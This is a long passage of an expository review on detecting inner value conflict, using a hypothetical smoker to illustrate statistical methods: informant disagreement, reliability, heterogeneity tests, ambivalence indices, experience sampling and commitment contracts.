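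Agreement can also be more useful than disagreement. In *The discrepancies in parent and teacher reports of children's behavioral inhibition* (Sulyok, Miklósi and colleagues, 2024), parents and teachers rated 318 preschool children for behavioural inhibition, a tendency to withdraw from unfamiliar people and situations. The children whom both adults rated as highly inhibited had the most emotional and peer problems, averaging 5.45 on the parents' ratings of these problems, compared with 3.24 in the next highest group. However, the same adults rated both inhibition and problems, so their general impression of a child may have influenced both ratings.

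In the largest recent study, the best informant depended on the outcome. Sideridis and Alghamdi (2026), in *Whose School Is Safe?*, analysed reports on school safety from children, teachers and principals in 12,955 schools across 63 education systems. They found that neither unreliable averages nor the bunching of adults' ratings at the top of the scale explained the weak agreement between informants. They divided the pupils at random so that no child supplied both a safety report and an outcome.

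Correlations between informants were typically below 0.10. Together, the three reports explained only 1% to 13% of the differences between schools. The children's reports accounted for 95% of the explained variance in pupils' sense of belonging. For mathematics scores, their share was 44%, and the three kinds of informant contributed about equally.

Sideridis and Alghamdi caution that some of the disagreement may come from asking different questions. On the questionnaires, children reported whether they felt safe, teachers whether the school had effective security policies, and principals how much of a problem fights were. The same caution applies to smokers, because Ana's survey answer about whether she wants to quit for good and a count of the cigarettes she smoked today differ in subject as well as channel.

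### A test of the Satellite Model

Charamut and colleagues tested the Satellite Model, a method that turns disagreement between informants into separate scores. Helena Kraemer and colleagues proposed it in 2003 and named it after satellite navigation, in which a receiver needs signals from several well-separated positions to work out where it is. The researcher picks informants who differ in known ways, then uses both the differences between their reports and what the reports have in common.

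The study included 134 adolescents aged 14 or 15. Each adolescent and a parent filled in six questionnaires on social anxiety and related problems, such as depression and fear of being judged. The adolescents also took part in role-plays, a conversation and a short speech with young research staff who posed as unfamiliar peers. Untrained observers watched recordings of these tasks and filled in the same six questionnaires about each adolescent.

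The parent and the observer see the adolescent from outside, each in a different setting, while the adolescent knows both settings from the inside. For each questionnaire, the researchers ran a principal components analysis, which replaces correlated scores with the same number of uncorrelated weighted sums. The trait component gave all three reports positive weights. The context component gave the observer's and the parent's reports weights of opposite sign, and the perspective component gave both outsiders' reports the opposite sign from the adolescent's own. The researchers summed each component across the six questionnaires and correlated the totals with four outcomes.

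| Outcome (and who rated it) | Trait | Context | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social anxiety during the tasks (trained observers) | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Social skills during the tasks (trained observers) | −0.48 | −0.28 | −0.11 |
| Conflict between parent and adolescent (parent) | 0.13 | −0.27 | 0.25 |
| Arousal at rest (adolescent) | 0.38 | 0.02 | −0.27 |

A high context score means the untrained observer saw more problems than the parent did, and a high perspective score means the outsiders saw more problems than the adolescent reported. Parents reported more conflict at home when they saw more problems than the observer did. The trait score, which captures what the informants agreed on, had no reliable correlation with conflict, so a researcher who kept only that score would have missed the link between conflict and the informants' disagreement. The trait score explained 26% of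 the variance in social anxiety during the tasks, and the context score explained a further 6%.

Some of these correlations could arise because the same people supplied both measures. The parents who rated the conflict were also one of the three informants, and the adolescents rated their own arousal. A parent with a gloomy view of the adolescent might report both more symptoms and more conflict. The 0.24 for context is better evidence because the trained observers who rated anxiety were not among the three informants, although they watched the adolescents in the same tasks as the untrained observers.

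The labels also need checking, because three reports always yield three components, whether or not the components mean anything. On the questionnaire about fear of being judged, the untrained observer's report correlated at only 0.17 with the trait component, so that component mostly reflected agreement between parent and adolescent. Charamut and colleagues warn that researchers can name a component without understanding it, which is why they compared the components with outside measures.

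A simple version for Ana and Ben uses fixed weights. The researcher keeps the average and adds two contrasts: self-report minus the mean of the other two channels, and behaviour minus the brain measure. In that order, Ana's results are 0.5, −3.75 and 0.5, and Ben's are 0.5, 0 and 0. Anyone could work back from these numbers to the original scores. The contrasts also show where the disagreement lies, since about 99% of Ana's Q comes from the one between her self-report and the other two channels.

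The analogy with informants is limited because parents and teachers see a child in different settings, and a child who is loud at home and quiet at school need not be in conflict. The research on informants therefore supports the claim that disagreement between measures can carry real information, but it does not show that the information concerns conflict within a person. To use the Satellite Model for values, a researcher would need channels that differ in known ways, a sample large enough to estimate the components, and an outside sign of conflict, such as distress about smoking, to check the components against.

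### Method factors and latent differences

Two other models estimate the disagreement between channels after removing measurement noise. Both require at least two measures from each channel, such as two questionnaires and two records of smoking, because one measure per channel is not enough to separate a lasting disagreement from a chance error.

The psychologist Michael Eid proposed a model in 2000 that makes one method the reference. If the reference is behaviour, the model predicts each person's self-report from the noise-free part of their behaviour:

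self-report = a + b × behaviour + method factor + error.

The method factor is the part of the self-report score that remains after the prediction, apart from error. If people who smoke as much as Ana average +1 on self-report, her score of −2 puts her at −3 on the method factor. Unlike Q, this number has a direction, and a researcher can check whether it predicts attempts to quit.

However, the method factor compares Ana with other people. Suppose most heavy smokers dislike smoking, and those who smoke as much as she does average −1.5 on self-report. Her factor score would then be only −0.5, although nothing about her had changed. If everyone in the sample were in the same conflict, the model would absorb it into a and b, and everyone would score close to zero. This could easily happen with smokers, since most of them say they want to quit. The choice of reference method also matters, because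 it determines what the shared part of the scores means.

A latent difference model subtracts a person's noise-free score on one channel from their noise-free score on another, so it doesn't compare them with other people. If Ana's scores contained no noise, her difference between self-report and behaviour would be −4, whatever other smokers scored. The average difference in the sample doesn't have to be zero, so the model can represent a conflict that everyone shares.

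But the subtraction makes sense only if the two channels use the same scale. If a researcher decided that a pack a day should count as +1 rather than +2, Ana's difference would shrink to −3. Zero must also mean the same thing on both scales. This is a reasonable assumption for two questionnaires with identical wording, but it needs a separate argument for a questionnaire and a cigarette count.

Psychologists often check whether scales are comparable by testing for measurement invariance, meaning that a measure works the same way under different conditions. The test suits exams, where a question that is harder for one ethnic group than for another of equal ability is a flaw. De Los Reyes and colleagues argue that it does not suit reports from different informants, because anyone who uses it must assume that differences between conditions are irrelevant to what they are measuring. They call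 for a moratorium on using it to detect disagreement between informants about children's mental health. The same problem arises if a researcher tests self-report and behaviour for invariance and treats every failure as bias, because some failures may reflect inner conflict.

### Response surfaces instead of difference scores

The obvious way to test whether disagreement predicts something else, such as distress, is to subtract one channel's score from another's and correlate this difference score with the outcome. The organisational psychologist Jeffrey Edwards has criticised this practice since the 1990s. A difference score carries the noise of both channels, and it can predict an outcome that has nothing to do with disagreement.

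Suppose that smokers' distress depends only on how much they say they dislike smoking. If self-report and behaviour have equal variances and are uncorrelated, behaviour minus self-report will still correlate at 0.71 with distress. A researcher might conclude that conflict causes distress, although how much people smoke has no effect on it. The same problem arose with the children who perceived little warmth.

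Edwards's alternative is to keep the two scores separate in a regression. If S is self-report and B is behaviour, then

distress = b₀ + b₁S + b₂B + b₃S² + b₄SB + b₅B² + error.

The fitted values form a surface above a plane with S and B as its axes. Using a difference score means assuming that b₁ and b₂ are equal in size and opposite in sign, and that the last three coefficients are zero. Researchers can test this assumption with the regression.

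To see the effect of disagreement, the researcher follows the surface along the line where B = −S. People like Ana are near one end of the line, and people who praise smoking but don't smoke are near the other. If the curvature along this line, b₃ − b₄ + b₅, is positive, distress increases as the scores move apart in either direction. The slope in the middle, b₁ − b₂, shows whether one direction is worse. The researcher should also check the line where the scores agree, because if distress rises at both ends of that line too, extreme scores might be the cause rather than disagreement.

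This method needs a common scale, a separately measured outcome, and a large sample with many people whose scores disagree. If nearly everyone is near the line of agreement, the estimated surface away from it is mostly guesswork. Squaring and multiplying the scores also magnifies the noise in S and B. The method gives no score for an individual, so it can show whether disagreement matters among smokers in general but not whether Ana is in conflict.

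### Asking about each side separately

Conflict can also disappear before anyone combines the channels, because a single question may force both sides of it into one answer. Suppose people must choose between two options, and the group splits evenly. Everyone may be answering at random, half may firmly prefer one option and half the other, or nobody may have a strict preference and people may pick one only because they must. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved that no test on anonymous forced choices between two options can tell these cases apart.

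Asking the same people again shows which preferences are firm. In the firmly divided group, two different people disagree half the time, but each person gives the same answer both times. Allowing people to abstain shows how many have no strict preference. The proofs concern differences between people, and the only tests used synthetic data. An abstention is also ambiguous, because ties, refusals and options that people cannot compare all count as the same response. A smoker who doesn't care about cigarettes and one who feels strongly both ways might both abstain.

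Attitude researchers deal with this by asking for two ratings. They ask a person to consider only the good things about smoking and rate how positive she feels, and then to consider only the bad things and rate how negative she feels. If P is the positive rating and N the negative one, the Griffin index of ambivalence is

(P + N)/2 − |P − N|.

The first term is the average strength of the two reactions, and the second subtracts the difference between them. The index is therefore high only when both reactions are strong. The examples in the table use a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (extremely).

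| Positive rating | Negative rating | Net attitude (P − N) | Griffin index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |

An ordinary scale from dislike to like would probably put the people in the top two rows at the same midpoint, although one is torn and the other is indifferent. The index separates them, but it gives the indifferent person the same score as someone with ratings of 4 and 2, who likes smoking a great deal and has some reservations. This happens because each extra point on the weaker reaction raises the index by 1.5, while each extra point on the stronger one lowers it by 0.5. Researchers should therefore report both ratings along with the index.

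This method needs only two questions and no brain scanner or record of behaviour. It can detect conflict in someone whose three channels agree near zero, such as a person torn over a job offer. But it works only if the person is able and willing to report both sides. If Ana gave smoking the lowest positive rating and the highest negative one, she would get the lowest possible score, −0.5, even though she smokes heavily. A researcher could also look for both sides in her behaviour, by counting the cigarettes she smokes and, separately, the nicotine patches she buys.

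## Checking that the disagreement exceeds measurement noise

Two channels can disagree about a person who has no inner conflict, because each contains measurement noise. Suppose self-report and behaviour both measure the same value without bias, and each has an error variance of 1. Their scores still differ by more than 2 points in about 16% of people. A gap of 4 points or more, like the one between Ana's self-report and her behaviour, occurs in about one person in 200. If the error variances are 4, a gap that wide occurs in about 16% of people, so Ana's gap would be poor evidence that she is torn about smoking.

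### How noise weakens the correlation between channels

Reliability is the share of the variance in a score that is not noise:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance).

Variance between people here refers to real, lasting differences. Researchers usually estimate reliability by measuring the same people twice and calculating an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The ICC is close to 1 if people keep their relative positions and close to 0 if their positions change at random.

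Noise makes the correlation between two channels weaker than the correlation between the things they measure. Psychologists call this attenuation. If r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two channels, then on average

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r_xx × r_yy).

If the true correlation between self-report and behaviour is 0.5, and their reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, a researcher will observe a correlation of about 0.35. Even if the two measured exactly the same thing, the expected correlation would be only 0.69. A weak correlation can therefore make it look as if many people say one thing and do another, even when much of the weakness comes from measurement noise.

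Dividing the observed correlation by the same square root estimates the true correlation, but only if the reliabilities are right. If the researcher assumes that behaviour has a reliability of 0.6 when it is really 0.3, she will estimate a true correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.71. The corrected correlation also describes a group, so a value well below 1 indicates that the channels rank people differently but doesn't identify which people have conflicting scores.

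### The reliability of a difference

To find those people, a researcher might subtract one channel's score from the other's. If the channels have equal variances and independent errors, and r_xy is the observed correlation between them, the reliability of the difference score is

((r_xx + r_yy)/2 − r_xy) / (1 − r_xy).

The formula follows from setting both variances to 1. The difference then has a variance of 2 − 2r_xy. Noise contributes (1 − r_xx) + (1 − r_yy) of this, which leaves r_xx + r_yy − 2r_xy for real differences. Dividing this remainder by the total variance gives the formula.

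If two channels have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and a correlation of 0.3, the reliability of their difference is 0.57. If the correlation is 0.5, the reliability falls to 0.40, so 60% of the variance in the difference is noise, compared with 20% and 40% in the individual channels.

The difference between two channels' scores becomes less reliable as the channels agree more, because subtracting one from the other removes what they share and keeps the noise of both. A gap in one person's scores is therefore more likely to be measurement noise in a population where most people do as they say.

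Weakly correlated channels give more reliable differences. With the same reliabilities and a correlation of 0.05, the reliability of the difference is 0.68. But a reliable difference is only one that tends to recur, and it can do so without anyone being in conflict if the channels measure unrelated things, such as how much people like smoking and how fast they press a key.

### Testing one person's scores

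Reliability describes a measure in a group of people. To judge whether Ana's own scores differ by more than chance, a researcher can use a heterogeneity test, which meta-analysts use to check whether several studies could share one true result. It starts from the hypothesis that all three channels measure a single value. The researcher calculates Q, the sum of squared deviations from the mean, but now divides each squared deviation by its channel's error variance:

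Q = Σ (score − mean)² / error variance.

The mean again gives noisier channels less weight. If the hypothesis is right, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with known variances, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of channels minus one.

If each error variance is 1, Ana's Q is still 9.5 and Ben's is still 0. Three channels give 2 degrees of freedom, so the p-value is exp(−Q/2), which is about 0.009 for Ana and 1 for Ben.

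The p-value is how often a smoker with a single value for smoking would get scores at least as far apart as Ana's, which is about nine times in 1,000. It is not the probability that Ana has a single value. A researcher who picked Ana out of 1,000 people because her scores were so far apart should expect some of the people she finds this way to have discordant scores only because of measurement noise.

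A high p-value isn't good evidence that someone has no inner conflict either. Suppose a person's true scores are −1 for self-report and +1 for both behaviour and brain response, so her words really do conflict with the other two. With an error variance of 1 on each channel, the test would detect this conflict at the 5% threshold only about three times in ten.

The result also depends heavily on the error variances, as Ana's scores show.

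| Assumed error variances (self-report, behaviour, brain) | Q | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 9.5 | 0.009 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 4.75 | 0.09 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 3.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 | 8.27 | 0.016 |

If every error variance is above about 1.6, Ana's disagreement no longer passes the 5% threshold. A researcher who distrusts self-report and gives it an error variance of 4 will find little evidence of any disagreement, because she has assumed that self-reports are often wrong by this much.

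Researchers can estimate a channel's error variance by multiplying the variance of its scores by one minus its reliability. The last row of the table shows the results for channels with a score variance of 4 and reliabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. For Ana, the error variance matters, not the reliability itself. If smokers hardly differ in how much they value smoking, a precise measure will have low reliability because there is little real variance to detect, but it can still show that one smoker's channels disagree.

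Like a latent difference model, the test requires all three measures to use the same scale. Suppose a researcher sets the zero of the brain measure 3 points too low, so that Ben's brain score is 3.5 instead of 0.5, while his other two scores remain 0.5. His Q rises from 0 to 6 and his p-value falls to 0.05, although Ben himself hasn't changed. More scans would make this false result look more certain, because each scan would contain the same error.

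Standardising each channel within the sample sets zero at the average smoker, so the test would show whether Ana's position among smokers differs between channels, not whether she is for smoking on one channel and against it on another. The researcher could instead express all three scores in money: what Ana says a cigarette is worth to her, what she pays for one, and the bid her brain response predicts. The brain score would then include any error in that prediction.

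The best way to reduce noise is to measure Ana repeatedly. If the errors on different days are independent, averaging four measurements divides the error variance by four. If each channel's error variance is 4, one measurement per channel gives Ana a p-value of 0.30. If the researcher measured every channel on four days and the averages were −2, +2 and +1.5, the p-value would be 0.009 again.

Repeated measurements also let the researcher estimate the noise from how much Ana's own scores vary around each channel's average. Without them, the researcher has to assume that Ana is as consistent as other people. This noise estimate is uncertain, so the researcher uses an F test instead of the chi-squared test. If four days of measurements gave an estimated error variance of 4 for every channel, the F test would give a p-value of 0.04, compared with 0.009 from the chi-squared test.

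Repeating a measurement helps less when the repeats share errors. If Ana fills in four questionnaires in one afternoon, the same bad mood may affect all of them, and she may remember her earlier answers. Her wish to smoke may also actually change from day to day. A researcher looking for a lasting disagreement can reasonably treat these changes as noise, but doing so would hide a conflict that comes and goes.

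### Surveys and tasks

Research on self-regulation, the ability to steer one's behaviour towards longer-term goals, shows most clearly how noisy real measures are and how much of their disagreement comes from noise. Psychologists measure self-regulation with surveys about people's habits and with computer tasks, such as withholding a key press when a signal appears. These surveys and tasks measure self-control rather than how much people value things, so they are only a rough guide to the channels in Ana's case.

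*Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues, 2019) analysed data from 522 people who spent about ten hours completing surveys and 37 tasks online. *Correlation Database of 60 Cross-Disciplinary Surveys and Cognitive Tasks Assessing Self-Regulation* (Mazza, Smyth and colleagues, 2021) published the correlations. Across 9,108 pairs of one survey score and one task score, the average absolute correlation was 0.049 and the largest was 0.271. In a sample of this size, chance would produce an average of about 0.035 if every true correlation were zero.

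Many of these pairs combined measures that were barely related, which lowers the average correlation. But some closely related measures correlated no more strongly. One survey asks people whether they do and say things without stopping to think. Its impulsiveness score correlated at only −0.023 with how long they spent planning in the Tower of London, a puzzle that rewards thinking ahead.

Surveys correlated more strongly with one another (0.202 on average) than tasks did (0.087). Some of this correlation came from similar wording. Mazza and colleagues note that the two most strongly correlated surveys (0.879) both include a question about whether the person would enjoy water skiing.

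To check reliability, Eisenberg and colleagues had 150 of the participants repeat the whole battery within four months. They report mean ICCs of 0.80 for surveys and 0.45 for tasks, and label these as the type of ICC that describes an average over both sessions. By the standard conversion, single-session reliability would be roughly 0.67 for surveys and 0.29 for tasks.

With those reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.5 between a survey and a task would appear as only 0.22, which is still more than four times the average that Mazza and colleagues found. Noise therefore can't fully explain the low average unless the typical true correlation is also small.

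Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale analysis of test–retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*, concluded that surveys were more appropriate than tasks for studying differences between people. Critics called this an overstatement in a published reply. They argued that tasks are highly reliable when a statistical model extracts what several of them have in common (the latent level), and that tasks predict real behaviour in ways that questionnaires do not. The original researchers answered that they were comparing the measures as psychologists currently use them, and had not ruled out better tasks.

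Results from the battery support the reply more strongly on reliability than on prediction. When Eisenberg and colleagues reduced the task scores to five factors, people's factor scores were highly stable between sessions, and more stable than their scores on separate tasks. Tasks mostly failed to predict outcomes such as drinking and smoking, while surveys predicted them modestly well. However, people reported these outcomes themselves, which probably gave the surveys an advantage.

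It therefore makes sense for someone modelling values to combine several behavioural measures before comparing them with self-report. But the combined task scores, though reliable, still had little in common with the survey responses.

Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, offer two explanations for such results, which they also find in research on empathy, risk preference and creativity. One is that many tasks have poor reliability because psychologists designed them to show effects that nearly everyone shares. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the letters in a printed word, and nearly everyone takes longer when the word names a different colour. People vary so little in this effect that it is easy to demonstrate, but this also makes the task bad at telling them apart. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2018) describe this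 problem in *The reliability paradox*. Short tasks are also noisy, so Dang and colleagues recommend more trials and statistical models that separate out trial-to-trial variation.

Their other explanation is that tasks and surveys involve different response processes. In a task, people are usually asked to do their best in an unusual situation, while in a survey they are asked how they typically behave. Some reliable tasks still correlate weakly with surveys, and correcting for unreliability does not always raise the correlation. For example, people with manipulative or callous traits reported less empathy than others but did about as well on reliable tests of it, so they seemed able to empathize but not inclined to.

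Wennerhold and Friese (2020) make a similar point about temptation in *Why Self-Report Measures of Self-Control and Inhibition Tasks Do Not Substantially Correlate*. Most people can choose an apple over a chocolate bar on any one occasion, but they differ in how often they do. Wennerhold and Friese add that a single task session captures one moment, whereas a survey answer summarises many. They suggest giving people the same task repeatedly in daily life and averaging the results.

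Dang and colleagues give some evidence that repeated testing can help even when a task is bad at comparing people. In a study that tracked people through the day, changes in a person's performance on a task that requires withholding responses predicted whether they would snack in the next hour, but differences in performance between people did not. Such a task might help show when Ana's control over her smoking weakens, even if it doesn't show whether she has more control than Ben.

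Reliability also varies a great deal between tasks, and is fairly high for some that involve choosing between rewards. In *EMOTICOM*, a battery of tests of emotion and motivation, the ICC was 0.70 for delay discounting, which measures how much people prefer smaller rewards now to larger ones later. It was only 0.15 for how quickly people learned from wins.

A few tasks try to measure conflict directly by setting a reward against something unpleasant. *Long-term stability of computational parameters during approach-avoidance conflict* retested a mixed group of psychiatric patients and healthy people after a year. The ICC was 0.52 for the estimated strength of each person's conflict and 0.46 for how uncertain their decisions were. Some of the change may have been real, but a single session would still be weak evidence of how conflicted someone usually is.

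In *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control*, Michel, Garnier-Allain and colleagues (2026) estimated how quickly each of 144 psychology students could stop a response already under way. They expected students who said they act rashly when emotional to stop more slowly. Instead, they found moderate evidence that stopping speed and self-reported rashness were unrelated, although they had followed the recommended design for the task. This result alone cannot show whether the stopping time is noisy or measures something else. But Michel and colleagues also cite a large preregistered study by Huang and colleagues in which behavioural measures of impulsivity had lower retest reliability than self-reports.

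### Brain measures

Brain measures are probably even noisier. In *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020) collected studies that had scanned people at least twice during the same task. The average ICC was 0.397 across 77 sets of results for which researchers had reported every ICC they calculated, and 0.705 across 13 other sets for which they had reported only the higher ones. Those 13 sets alone would make the measures seem much more reliable than they are.

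Elliott and colleagues then analysed newer scans from two projects, one of which had scanned 45 people twice and the other 20. Across the two projects, participants did eleven commonly used tasks, including some in which they could win money. The ICCs for activity in the brain region each task was meant to activate ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. In the same projects, ICCs for measures of brain structure, such as the thickness of the cortex, were mostly around 0.9, so the scanners themselves did not cause the low ICCs.

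Every task did activate its target region when Elliott and colleagues averaged over people. As with the Stroop task, these tasks can produce a strong average response and still rank people inconsistently. Low reliability therefore does not undermine the finding that vmPFC activity rises with people's bids, if that finding comes from comparing items within each person and averaging the results. But it does make it risky to conclude from one scan each that Ana's brain responds more favourably to cigarettes than Ben's.

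Elliott and colleagues found that measurements were more reliable in the cortex than in deeper regions. This suggests that scores from the vmPFC will be more consistent than scores from the ventral striatum, although none of their eleven tasks measured the value of particular goods such as cigarettes.

Brain scores can also be less reliable than behaviour in the same task. In *The YOUth cohort study*, adults in a scanner repeated a task that required them to withhold responses. The average ICC was 0.85 for behaviour but only 0.44 and 0.52 for two measures of brain activity. If Ana's behaviour and brain response disagreed, a reliability gap like this would be a reason to doubt the brain score first.

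Part of the trouble is that researchers usually score a brain response by subtracting activity in one condition from activity in another. For example, they might subtract activity while someone looks at pencils from activity while she looks at cigarettes. This removes most of what is stable about a person's brain activity, because the two conditions share it, so the difference is less reliable than either measurement. *Reliability of the fMRI-based assessment of self-evaluation* compared scans taken a year apart and found that activity while people judged themselves or others was reliable in some regions, but the difference between judging themselves and judging others was not.

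Elliott and colleagues recommend collecting more data from each person, and cite early evidence that this helps. They also suggest statistical methods that use patterns across the whole brain instead of the average in one region. They cite a recommended ICC of 0.9 for interpreting an individual's score and 0.8 for clinical use. If noise is independent from one scan to the next, averaging about six scans would raise a measure's reliability from 0.397 to 0.8, and averaging about fourteen would raise it to 0.9. Few studies could scan each smoker that often, and the pictures of cigarettes might no longer produce the same response by the later scans.

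## Telling conflict apart from misreporting, context and a change of mind

Even if Ana's words and behaviour disagree every time a researcher measures them, inner conflict is only one of several possible explanations. The researcher can often tell these explanations apart by changing the method, time or place of measurement, because they predict different results.

### What else could cause a lasting disagreement

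Ana may enjoy smoking and deny it because she expects disapproval. If so, her answers should become more favourable to smoking when they are anonymous, or when a misleading answer would cost her money, while her smoking stays the same. Embarrassment can distort behaviour too, since smokers may smoke less than usual when they know someone is counting.

The two channels may also disagree because the researcher measured them in different settings. A researcher might interview Ana in a clinic on Monday and count her cigarettes in a bar on Friday. Ana might sincerely oppose smoking when she is in the clinic and sincerely favour it when she is in the bar. If so, her words and behaviour should agree whenever the researcher measures both in the same place.

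Missing information can have the same effect. Perhaps Ana objects to smoking because it harms her lungs, but wrongly believes that her brand is safe. Given that belief, her smoking is consistent with her values, and the disagreement should shrink once she learns that her brand is harmful.

Or Ana may have changed her mind after the interview. If the change lasts, the disagreement will disappear when the researcher repeats both measurements. It is harder to classify someone who resolves every morning to quit and decides every evening that one more cigarette is fine. She never acts against the judgement she holds at that moment, so she isn't akratic in the strict sense. But if she reliably opposes her smoking when she reflects on it, she is still in conflict.

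Finally, the channels may measure different things. Wennerhold and Friese distinguish what people can do once, when they try, from what they usually do. Ana might get through a two-hour laboratory session without smoking and still smoke all weekend. A general attitude also differs from an attitude to a single act. Someone can want to quit by the summer and decide to smoke today without contradicting themselves. If this is the explanation, the disagreement should disappear when the question and the behaviour concern the same cigarette.

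More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and any of them can be true of someone who is also in conflict. Ana, for example, may be both torn and embarrassed. Evidence for a rival explanation therefore weakens the case for conflict but does not rule it out.

### Asking about one urge at a time

A researcher can remove differences of time, place and subject by asking about a single desire while the person has it. Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues did this in *Everyday Temptations* (2012) using experience sampling, in which people answer short questions at moments throughout their daily lives. For a week, 205 adults wore beepers and supplied 7,827 reports of desires. The researchers examined how strong each desire was, how much it conflicted with the person's other goals, whether the person tried to resist it and whether they acted on it.

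A companion paper, *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist* (Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister, 2012), compared kinds of desire and found that stronger desires did not always involve more conflict. Desires for non-alcoholic drinks were slightly stronger on average than desires to eat (4.27 against 4.03), but their average conflict score was less than half as high (0.37 against 0.84). Desires to sleep had a conflict score of 1.69. People tried to resist 44% of their desires to eat, and ate anyway in 22% of those cases. So for about one in ten desires to eat, the person tried to resist but failed, which is close to what philosophers mean by akrasia. People tried to resist 61% of their desires to sleep, and gave in to 15% of those.

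According to In-Mind's *Yielding to temptation*, a summary of this research, people feel desires during about half of their waking time. About a third of these desires conflict with other goals, and people fail to suppress a conflicting desire about one time in six. If that is right, most conflicts end with people doing what they say they should, and a researcher who looked only for mismatches between words and behaviour would miss roughly five conflicts out of six.

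Sampling desires as they occur largely rules out a change of mind or a difference in setting, but not socially desirable answers, because the participants themselves reported whether they had resisted and whether they had given in. A desire can also conflict with a goal without the person disowning the desire, as when someone wants to nap at her desk but presumably has nothing against sleep.

The setting also affects the conflict itself. According to the British Psychological Society's summary of the study, desires provoked more conflict at work than anywhere else, and people resisted less when others nearby were indulging. A smoker might feel torn at the office but at ease on holiday. Measurements taken only at the office would be accurate but would exaggerate how conflicted she is in general.

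It is useful to know whether someone tried to resist because the attempt concerns one act. If Ana tried not to light a particular cigarette and then lit it, the researcher can't dismiss her objection as a vague attitude to smoking. If she did not try, she may have had no objection, or she may have given up resisting because it never works. A self-control questionnaire is not a good measure of successful resistance. Wenzel et al. (2026), in *Beyond resistance*, cite evidence that people with high self-control report fewer conflicts between their desires and their goals, but are not necessarily better at resisting desires in the moment.

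Regret is more ambiguous, because people also regret choices they fully supported at the time if they later learn something new or the outcome is unlucky. It is better to ask Ana whether, knowing only what she knew then, she would have wanted to act differently. If she resisted beforehand and still wishes she had refrained on that basis, a single change of mind is an unlikely explanation. But an embarrassed smoker could falsely claim both, so the researcher still has to check whether Ana is being honest.

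### Private answers and costly choices

The simplest test for embarrassment is to compare the answers people give an interviewer with those they give anonymously. Where people don't trust a promise of anonymity, a researcher can use randomised response. Each smoker is asked whether she wants to quit, and tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads she says "yes", and otherwise she answers truthfully. Nobody can tell whether an individual said "yes" because of the coin, but the researcher can estimate the share of smokers who want to quit. If that share is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.5 + 0.5p.

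Suppose 68% of smokers tell an interviewer that they want to quit, and 80% say "yes" in the coin version. The estimate of p is then 60%, so embarrassment may account for about 8 percentage points of the original figure. To estimate p as precisely as honest direct answers would, the method needs about 2.7 times as many people. It also gives no result for Ana, because the coin hides her true answer from the researcher.

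To check an individual's answer, the researcher can attach a financial cost to it. The researcher could offer Ana a choice between a course of nicotine patches and $30 in cash. If she takes the patches, she probably isn't just trying to please the interviewer.

But a costly choice is itself behaviour. If Ana chooses between a cigarette and a dollar while she is craving a cigarette, the craving may determine her choice, in which case the researcher has measured her behaviour twice. The researcher learns more from a choice about what Ana will do later, such as whether she will pay to make it harder for herself to smoke in the future.

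### Paying to restrict one's own choices

A commitment contract restricts or penalises a person's own future choices. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) limits the term to contracts with no possible financial gain. A person has no reason to accept such a contract if she expects to act as she now wishes, and she has a reason to refuse it if she expects to learn more and perhaps change her mind, since she will want to remain free to do so. Accepting therefore suggests that she foresees acting against her present wishes and wants to prevent it.

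In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman tested such a contract, in which smokers staked their own money on quitting and lost it if they failed. Carrera and colleagues list this study among 33 on commitment contracts and give its take-up as 11%. Across the studies of contracts with penalties, take-up averaged 22% when people risked their own money and 47% when the researchers provided it. A smoker who risks her own savings probably isn't signing up just to be polite, so the 11% is fairly persuasive evidence that some smokers want protection from their own later choices.

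Some of the other 89% may also have been in conflict. They may have had no money to spare, or they may not have foreseen that they would give in, and so saw no need for a penalty. Even a smoker who expects to give in can have good reason to refuse the penalty.

Suppose a day without cigarettes is worth 80 cents to her, and the effort of abstaining costs her anything from nothing to a dollar, with every amount equally likely. She would like to abstain whenever the effort costs less than 80 cents, but she expects to give in whenever it costs more than 64. Without a contract, she gains about 31 cents a day on average. With a penalty so heavy that she always abstains, she gains 30 cents, because she also abstains on days when it isn't worth the effort. No smaller penalty does better than no contract.

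Carrera and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. When there is even a moderate chance that the effort will exceed the benefit, few people should want a commitment contract, however well they understand their own weaknesses. The high take-up in many experiments is therefore puzzling, and suggests that people may also accept such contracts for other reasons.

### Limits on phone use

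The most extensive evidence that people want to restrict themselves comes from an experiment on phone use, reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they used their phones, so the measure of behaviour did not depend on their memory. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which it grouped together as social media.

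A randomly chosen 60% of participants could also set a daily time limit for each app. A new or changed limit took effect the next day, so nobody could remove one immediately. Most participants could ask for extra time when they reached a limit, but many had to wait for it.

Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, but about 89% of those with access set limits that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks of the 12-week period. Access to the limits reduced social media use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. About 12 minutes of this went to other apps on the phone, so people who wanted to use Facebook less did not necessarily want to use their phones much less.

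Setting a limit cost participants nothing, so the researchers also asked how much money they would give up to keep the feature for another three weeks. Participants chose between the feature and a series of cash payments, and a computer picked about one person in 500 to receive what they had chosen. On average, participants valued the feature at $4.20. About 58% would give up some money for it, and 20% would give up more than $10. The 58% figure is a more cautious estimate of how many people wanted the restriction than the 89% figure.

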